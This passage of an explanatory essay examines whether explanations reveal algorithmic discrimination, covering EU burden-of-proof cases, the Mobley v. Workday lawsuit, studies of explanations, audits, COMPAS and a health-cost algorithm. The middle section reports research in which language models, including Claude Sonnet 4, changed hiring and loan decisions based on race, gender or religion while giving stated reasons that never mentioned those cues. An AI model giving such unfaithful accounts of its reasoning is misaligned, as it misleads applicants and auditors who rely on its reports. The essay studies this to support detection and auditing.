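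In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often the authorities' methods had affected parents of different origins. It concluded that the differences were large enough to presume discrimination against parents of foreign origin, so the tax administration had to prove otherwise in individual cases.

### Opacity and the burden of proof

This division of the burden of proof comes from European discrimination law. A person who complains has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer or institution must then prove that there was none. Someone like Ana has difficulty getting those initial facts. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on this problem in two employment cases, neither of which involved an algorithm.

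The *Danfoss* case (1989) concerned a Danish company that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for things like training and flexibility. In a group of 157 workers, the men earned 6.85 percent more on average than the women. A woman knew what she earned but not how the company had worked out her supplement, so she couldn't compare her treatment with a man's.

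The Court ruled that an employer has to prove its pay practice isn't discriminatory if the pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. The Court reasoned that workers would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

If Ana knew that the lender approved 96 percent of group A and 68 percent of group B, a similar rule would require the lender to explain the gap, and "short job tenure" wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. But Ana has figures for only one applicant, unlike the woman in *Danfoss*, who had figures for many employees.

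Galina Meister's position was closer to Ana's. She was born in Russia in 1961 and had an engineering degree that Germany recognized. She applied for a software developer job at a German company, which rejected her without an interview. When the company advertised a similar job, she applied again, and it again rejected her without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever had got the job.

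In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law didn't entitle a rejected job applicant to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it added that an employer's refusal to provide any information could be one of the facts that help to establish a presumption of discrimination. The national court should consider the refusal alongside other facts, such as whether the applicant's qualifications fitted the job and whether the company had twice failed to interview her.

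Meister still lost in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labor Court decided that she hadn't shown enough to create a presumption of discrimination, even with the company's silence. Under *Danfoss*, opacity shifts the burden of proof when combined with statistics about a group. Under *Meister*, a person without statistics can use opacity as supporting evidence, but may need a lot of other evidence as well.

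### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, Derek Mobley had to overcome a similar obstacle before he could demand Workday's data. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down.

The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court found that his own experience wasn't enough to show that a specific employment practice had caused a broad disparity. It was also unclear which tool he was objecting to and who had used it. An applicant who sees only a web form and a rejection email would struggle to identify either.

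In his second, more detailed complaint, he alleged that Hewlett Packard had rejected him for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mobley's résumé lists his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation in 1995. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer his race and age from these facts.

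In July 2024, the judge let the claims of indirect discrimination go ahead. Courts don't usually infer a disparity from what happened to one person, and her ruling cites an earlier case that refused to do so from "a single data point". But Mobley had more than 100 rejections from employers in different industries, and the common factor was Workday. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and being aware of a tool's effects isn't enough to show intent. He can ask to revive those claims if Workday's own documents show that it meant to discriminate.

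At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. Lin therefore didn't find that Workday had discriminated against Mobley, or even that its software had rejected him.

Workday's overall offer rate is one way to gauge how much Mobley's 100 rejections would have proved at trial. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had an independent 1 in 13 chance, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be (12/13)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

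The applications weren't independent, because he presumably sent out much the same work history each time. If employers didn't like that history, it would lower his chances everywhere, with or without biased software. He could also have been unlucky. If a million people each sent 100 applications at those odds, more than 300 of them would get no offers. A long run of rejections suggests that the applications had something in common, but it doesn't show what that was.

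Finding out whether a system discriminates requires comparing many applicants. In May 2025, Lin allowed the lawyers to notify other people over forty that they could join the age claim. She explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the central issue was whether Workday's recommendation system puts people over forty at a disadvantage, which could be decided for everyone on the same evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test she applied as a "low bar", and the only immediate result of passing it was that people would receive notices.

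Even identifying whom to notify required information that applicants didn't have. Employers can turn Workday's AI features on or off, and some of the features came from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2025 the court included people whom HiredScore's features had scored, ranked or screened, and required Workday to identify the customers that used those features.

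The case grew on June 22, 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. This denial doesn't address proxies, since a college and a graduation date are both ordinary facts about qualifications. The company also says it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups.

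On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers make the decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

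Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good argument against assuming that any particular rejection came from the software, but it is weaker evidence that the software makes no difference. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection much more likely. A proper test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off.

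The plaintiffs' expert hasn't done that for age. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Employers have good reasons not to ask about age, but as with lenders that don't record race, the missing data make indirect discrimination harder to prove, although applicants' graduation dates might allow a rough estimate of their ages.

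Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of early December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### Is silence evidence of discrimination?

Companies that face these claims can fairly object that saying nothing isn't a sign of guilt. They reject most applicants without giving a reason, whatever group the applicants belong to, and they have ordinary motives, such as saving money and protecting trade secrets. If honest and discriminatory lenders are equally likely to stay silent, Ana can't tell from a lender's silence which kind she is dealing with.

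The objection is right about the present, but it depends on how common silence is. Suppose that 10 percent of lenders discriminate and that 90 percent of those refuse to give reasons. If 60 percent of the honest lenders also refuse, the chance that a silent lender discriminates is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.14

which is hardly more than the 10 percent that Ana started with. But suppose that giving reasons became normal and only 5 percent of honest lenders still refused. The same calculation would give 0.67. Silence would then be a serious warning sign, although still not proof. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that laws requiring reasons could help even people who don't receive any, by making a refusal to explain more suspicious.

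They also support something like the Court's position in *Meister*. A judge who treated every unexplained rejection as discrimination would be wrong most of the time, but ignoring silence altogether would reward companies for withholding evidence, especially when the applicant can show that she was well qualified.

A lack of complaints also isn't evidence that a lender is fair. The invented lender refuses 320 people from group B, and each has a true and sensible-sounding reason to blame their job tenure. A regulator that waited for one of them to complain might never hear about district D, so it would have to compare the lender's decisions across the two groups.

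## Do explanations reveal discrimination when they are given?

The invented lender could send Ana a fuller explanation than "short job tenure". Its letter could truthfully list everything in her file, report how accurate the model is and compare her with similar applicants, but still leave out that the lender refuses 32 percent of group B and only 4 percent of group A. Experiments suggest that such information can make people trust a discriminatory model more.

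### A model that failed only Black men

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of their grades, test scores or class rank.

The model correctly predicts the results of 93.7 percent of the roughly 20,000 candidates in the data, who took the exam in the 1990s. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 percent of the time, because nearly all of them passed.

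The researchers recruited 83 people online. Each person saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group of 28 saw only the profile, the prediction and information about who had developed the model. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was accurate, but it didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair.

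People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent. They were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups, and trusted the model more than the group with the least information did.

Participants also rated the model's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. On race, the average was 3.9 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in each of the others. Ratings for gender, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. One of the 83 participants wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." Only three participants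 partly worked out what the model was using, and nobody got it completely right.

The result on agreement is fairly convincing, but the one on fairness is weaker. A difference this large in the race ratings would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time, and race was one of four fairness questions. A common correction for asking four questions would require that figure to be below 1.25 percent. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed real differences on the other three questions, where the averages differed in the same direction.

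A single counterfactual would have exposed this model's discrimination, since changing a Black man's race changes the prediction from fail to pass. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out using explanation methods to expose such a model. But the participants couldn't ask for a counterfactual. They saw only what the researchers chose to show them, just as someone reading a letter from a bank sees only what the bank chose to include.

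### Explanations that state the bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) told people directly how biased an AI was. The 48 participants, US residents with no special expertise, decided whether to grant parole to candidates with criminal histories from the COMPAS data. The researchers assigned each history to both Black and white candidates and to both men and women, so the histories carried no information about race or sex.

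Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a "fairness explanation". This was a chart that supposedly showed the size and direction of the AI's ethnic bias, and how much each feature contributed to it. The AI wasn't real. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time and its bias figures came from a random number generator, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend.

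Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These gaps shrank when participants had AI recommendations and shrank again when they also had explanations. The last column of this table, which is not from the study, gives the average gap for an unbiased participant who judges 60 percent of cases correctly, about the same accuracy as the real participants.

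| Condition | Cases | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and fairness explanation | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Eight cases include four Black candidates and four white ones. An unbiased participant might by chance get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. Such chance gaps tend to shrink as the number of cases grows. The gaps in the study shrank by about as much as would be expected from chance, so they may reflect the number of cases and not the explanations.

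Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of cases didn't matter significantly. That result is hard to reconcile with the table. The explanations may still have helped a little, but a convincing test would need the same number of cases in every condition.

Overall accuracy in the study stayed at about 60 percent, and people agreed with the AI about as often with the explanations as without them. They found the system harder to use with the explanations than when they worked alone, rating it 65 out of 100 compared with 76.

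The accuracy of decisions to deny parole rose from 45 percent without AI to 63 percent with the explanations, but this may also be partly an artifact. Half the candidates had reoffended, so a group that is 60 percent accurate overall must be right in more than half of its denials. The average per participant was only 45 percent, which suggests that participants who denied parole to very few candidates lowered it.

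### Searching for the bias

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard describes an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases involving age, gender and language fluency. Users can choose a characteristic such as age and see how four measures of fairness differ between groups.

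The participants had to choose a characteristic and name the group that suffered the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 got it right, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong, although only four of those named the wrong group. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who understood the measures better were not. The median score on a test of understanding was only 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent afterwards. People who already felt familiar with fairness measures thought they understood the dashboard well, but they scored hardly better than others.

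The main page displays the three groups with the worst scores, so someone can see which group does worst without knowing how the software calculated the scores. Deciding whether the gap is justified, or which of the four measures matters most, would take more understanding.

These studies differ most in what participants could see. Correll and colleagues gave people facts about one candidate at a time and about the model's overall accuracy, but nothing that compared the races. Participants in the parole study were told the direction of the bias, and FairAware listed outcomes by group. The studies also measured different things: agreement with a bad model, the evenness of people's own decisions, and the ability to find a group on a screen. A better comparison would add pass rates by race to the bar exam profiles and test whether people still trusted the model.

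In a real system, someone would have to produce the group figures before a fairness explanation could show them, so the explanation would mostly report the result of an audit.

### When a language model gives its reasons

Some employers now screen résumés with language models, which can write a paragraph of reasons for every applicant. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than a reason added afterwards, because the model generates its answer partly from that reasoning.

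Researchers can test whether explanations reveal discrimination by giving a model pairs of résumés that differ only in a cue such as the name. If the decisions differ systematically, they check whether the reasons mention the cue. By 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that models sometimes wrote plausible explanations that masked social bias. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 questions from the task Turpin's team designed, and compared the effect of each element of a question on the answers with the effect the explanations implied. The explanations consistently left out people's identities, whether or not these had affected the answer.

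Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models' hiring decisions on 111 real information technology résumés. They varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, this instruction worked. But when they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

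They then searched the stated reasons for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which invited Black and female applicants to interview 10 to 11 points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A few of these changes may have been random, since a model can answer the same question differently twice, but randomness wouldn't produce a gap that consistently favors one group.

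A college can have the same effect as a name. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one nearby. Several models favored applicants linked to the Black colleges. One of those colleges was Morehouse, which Derek Mobley attended, but he alleges that Workday's software held such facts against him.

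Researchers who choose which cues to test can miss a bias they didn't think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore had a language model suggest cues that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each cue, their software made pairs of applications with and without it, and ran them through seven models from 2025. It reported a hidden bias if the cue significantly shifted a model's decisions and that model cited the cue in no more than 30 percent of the responses where the decision had changed.

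Most of the hidden biases shifted acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women and five favored applicants with Black-sounding names. The method also detected cues that a standard test of race and gender would miss. Three models were more likely to approve loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two preferred applications written in a formal tone.

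One pair of loan applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and gave the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

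A high debt ratio sounds like a sensible reason, as does the invented lender's "short job tenure". Only someone with both responses could see that the model had applied the debt ratio inconsistently.

Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses mentioned one race-related cue 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But these mentions didn't necessarily acknowledge that race affected the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's responses would describe such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count even a denial like this as a mention, so their method can miss a bias when a model's response calls race irrelevant but race still affects the decision.

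Their method has other limits. A changed sentence may alter more than the intended cue, and the software can test only what the first language model suggests. They also use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, some of which may be legitimate, such as a preference for clear writing in a job that requires it. Still, when they deliberately gave a model secret biases, the method detected 85 percent of them.

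The direction of a bias is as hard to guess as its existence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back white applicants at a rate 2.12 percentage points higher than Black applicants. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to about 3 points in favor of Black applicants. Favoring either group is unequal treatment, and an employer that switches to a newer model may change which applicants are worse off.

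Which gender a model favors can also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions salaries 1 to 3 percent higher on average, although many models in the other studies favored women when choosing whom to interview.

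The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of gender from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés. This still raised the man's salary in three of the four models tested when they played an ordinary recruiter, and in one of the four when they played a senior HR expert with fairness training.

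The models also wrote a short recommendation for each candidate. The recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, but these descriptions mostly echoed words already in the résumés. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely made a significant difference to these measures of wording. A manager could therefore read two almost identical recommendations and still see a lower salary estimate for the woman.

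### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in dozens of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to these numbers can look for information about race or sex that the stated reasons leave out. For race, they average the activations for inputs that suggest a Black person and subtract the average for inputs that suggest a white person. The difference is a direction that tracks what the model has picked up about race.

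Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove most of the bias. If v is an activation, u is the direction for race (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups, they replaced v with

v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the white average is 6 along this direction and the Black average is 2, so b is the midpoint, 4. Every applicant moves to 4, including one who started at 5.5, while the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point.

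This is better evidence about what caused the gaps than anything the models wrote. The researchers found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, yet the edit also reduced the bias from college names. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college, although a college also signals prestige and location. For most models, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test only slightly, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

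A model's activations can also contain information about race when its decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved both groups equally often, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted by amplifying this difference and adding it back in the middle layers.

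Pushing white applicants' activations toward the Black average turned approvals into refusals, while pushing Black applicants' activations the other way had much less effect. Another model, Qwen2.5, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers argue that checking decisions alone isn't enough, because prompts or further training could bring back a suppressed bias, and they produced biased decisions with both methods.

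Their result is a warning about what could happen, and doesn't show that Gemma treated any of these applicants unfairly. They multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 before adding it, so the change was much larger than any name would produce. Some difference is also expected, because a model that reads names will represent them somehow. The researchers couldn't trace the difference to specific features, even with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations into parts people can interpret.

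Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how much expertise a model attributes to someone, which is closer to a hiring manager's judgment. Their measure was the difference between activations for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and those for sentences written by an apparent expert. Adding this difference to the activations of a small Gemma model raised its hiring rate from 50 to 75 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25 percent.

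They report that stating a person's race, gender or income changed this measure, even when the reading level of the model's answers stayed the same. If so, a model could rate one group as less competent without any sign of it in its answers. But the evidence on race and gender is unclear, because the paper's text describes differences between these groups while the caption of its main chart reports no significant ones.

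None of these methods gives a rejected applicant an explanation. They require many pairs of test cases and access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see. The results also describe how the model tends to behave, so they can't show why it rejected a particular person.

### Who can check an explanation?

An institution can give explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, according to research reviewed by Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. People therefore need a way to check these explanations, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* how much data that takes when the institution won't share its model.

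They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of cases it covers. Ana's might be "we refuse applicants who have a short tenure and live in D". The local error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives a different answer from the model:

local error = P( rule's answer ≠ model's answer | person is in the region )

An auditor collects a random sample of people, along with their decisions and explanations, to estimate how many of the institution's explanations have a local error above some tolerance γ. To test Ana's explanation, the auditor needs other people in the sample who fall in the same region, and the smaller the region, the rarer they are.

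Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, there are models and explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that succeeds, if one ignores logarithmic factors, with about

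1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

cases, where ε is the margin of error. The lower limit shows that no cleverer analysis of the same kind of data can avoid the problem in general.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, Ana's rule covers a quarter of them, so checking it is easy. But an explanation that covers one person in a million would need about a million cases just to find one other person to compare. Explanations of models with many features can be much narrower than that. In one mathematical example, a linear explanation of a particular case either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers, or covers at most a share of

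1 / 3^(d − 1)

where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one case in 69 trillion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg designed this example to be difficult, and real loan data may be much less difficult. They accept that auditors could check the rules Anchors produces for tables with few features. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region where they are supposed to hold.

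A single recipient can't do this check. Ana has only her own decision and explanation, and her refusal is consistent with any rule under which people like her are refused. Suppose the lender falsely told her that it refuses everyone with a short job tenure, when it actually refuses 360 of the 800 such applicants, or 45 percent. If she found five other applicants with short tenures at random, the chance that the lender had refused all of them would be 0.45⁵, or about 2 percent, so she would almost certainly discover the lie.

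She would need to find people who got loans, though. If she joined a group of rejected applicants, every member with a short tenure would seem to confirm the lender's explanation. And if the explanations were narrow enough, even a large group that included successful applicants might not contain anyone she could compare herself with.

Much of the difficulty arises because the auditor sees only random cases. Someone who can run the model on chosen inputs can check a counterfactual in one attempt. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an independent auditor needs more access to the model, and perhaps to its training data. Their result therefore supports giving auditors that access more than it supports abandoning explanations.

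The reasons language models write are even harder to check this way, because they rarely state a rule. If a bank tells an applicant that their debt ratio is too high, but not what ratio would be acceptable or how much good credit would make up for it, its decisions about other applicants can't contradict that reason.

Passing the check wouldn't show that the lender is fair, either. An auditor who compared the explanation "short tenure and lives in D" with every decision by the invented lender would find no errors. To discover that the lender refuses members of group B eight times as often, the auditor would still have to know which applicants belonged to that group.

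## How can discrimination be found without explanations?

An auditor who has the lender's decisions and each applicant's group can find the gap between 4 and 32 percent without asking for explanations, because this kind of audit compares what happens to different people. Anyone who can fill in a form can run the simplest audits, but the most thorough ones require the model, its code and its training data.

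### Matched applications

An outsider can send an institution pairs of applications that match except for one cue, such as the name, and see whether the answers differ. Economists used this method to test employers long before anyone used it on language models. In the largest such study, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of the positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

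A consistent difference is strong evidence that the cue caused it, because nothing else separates the two sets of applications. But the tester has to change the right cue for the right kind of applicant. The invented lender ignores names, so changing the name would have no effect. Changing the address would have no effect either if the fictional applicant had a long job tenure, since S × P would be zero at both addresses. The tester would have to compare an address in district D with one outside it for an applicant with a short tenure. If that applicant has good savings, the risk is 0.45 in district D and 0.20 elsewhere.

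Even then, the tester wouldn't know how many real applicants the address affects, or whether people in D default more often. And some systems are hard to test with fictional people. The hiring company pymetrics scores applicants on how they play a set of online games, so a tester would have to play the games, and could hardly play them the same way twice.

### Comparing outcomes

With a list of real decisions and each applicant's group, an auditor can compare approval rates directly. Suppose the auditor samples 50 of the invented lender's applicants from each group and finds 2 refusals in group A and 16 in group B. To check whether luck could explain this, the auditor can use a two-proportion test:

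z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for everyone together, which is 82 out of 100. So

z = (0.96 − 0.68) / √[ 0.82 × 0.18 × (1/50 + 1/50) ] = 0.28 / 0.077 = 3.6

The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of approval. The actual gap is 3.6 times as large, which would happen by luck only about once in a few thousand samples. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens by luck about one time in twenty.

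The four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap. It comes from US guidelines for employers issued in 1978, and it treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The lender's ratio of 0.71 fails. (The rule concerns hiring, so for a lender it is only a yardstick.)

Either test can mislead when used alone. If a lender approves all ten applicants from group A and seven of ten from group B, the ratio is 0.70 but z is only 1.9. If it approves 96 percent of 10,000 applicants from one group and 94 percent of 10,000 from the other, z is 6.5 but the ratio is 0.98. US regulators therefore look for both a low ratio and a high z.

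The four-fifths rule also compares only approval rates. A lender that refused 1 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B would pass, with a ratio of 0.92 / 0.99 = 0.93, even though it refused group B eight times as often, as the invented lender does.

Neither test shows whether a disparity is justified. A z of 3.6 means the gap between the groups is probably not due to chance, but it could reflect a real difference in how often they default. To find out, the auditor needs repayment data. The auditor also has to check whether another rule would predict default about as well with a smaller gap.

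### Four million job applications

pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research. For each client, it had trained a model to recognize people who played the games like that client's current employees. Employers were likely to reject anyone the model didn't recommend.

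Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed both tests for Black applicants and 5.3 percent failed both for Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed for them.

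Pooling data can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a vendor's models recommended only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could be equal. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, but its example calculation appears to merge the data from all of a vendor's clients.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. The 10.6 percent figure is corrected to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. Without the correction, it would be 17.6 percent. A bigger weakness is that only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, and the results could change if the other applicants differed from those who did.

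This is good evidence that racial gaps can arise even when applicants only play games and the vendor tries to remove bias from every model, as pymetrics did. It doesn't show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

### Comparing mistakes

An auditor who also knows how people later behaved can compare how often the model was wrong about each group. The best-known example is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. Its reporters used public records requests to get the COMPAS reoffending risk scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

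| Score and what happened in two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

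The developer, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected the conclusion. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that these statistics ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. It favors measuring how often people with a given score go on to reoffend. By that measure, the results in the table look much more even. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest.

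Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as high inflated the error rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the gap was wider at the cut points the company suggested.

Both sides calculated their main figures correctly. Suppose that in each of two groups, a score flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 will reoffend, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40 percent. In a group of 1,000 where 400 will reoffend, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, or 27 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in the first.

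*Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof by Jon Kleinberg and others that this kind of conflict is unavoidable except in very special cases. So someone has to choose which kind of equality matters. A judge reading a score has reason to care about Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's.

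*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the journalists built their data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also inflated the 63 and 59 percent figures but hardly affected the false positive rates. More seriously, if the police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, some of the "correct" high scores may reflect policing.

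An audit of errors also requires outcomes for the people a model rated high risk. ProPublica could get these because the defendants were out of jail for an average of 623 days. The invented lender never learns whether the 16 group B applicants it refused would have repaid, so an auditor couldn't calculate its false positive rate.

### Health costs instead of illness

The outcome in the records may itself be the source of the bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm of a kind that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

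The algorithm predicted health care costs, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. If two patients have equally severe diabetes but one can rarely get to a doctor, that patient costs less, so an accurate prediction of costs gives them a lower score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

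An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs could have found nothing wrong. The researchers needed medical data that measured illness separately from costs, and needed to know what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. With both, they could identify the gap and its cause, and the cause suggested fixing it by predicting something closer to illness.

### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

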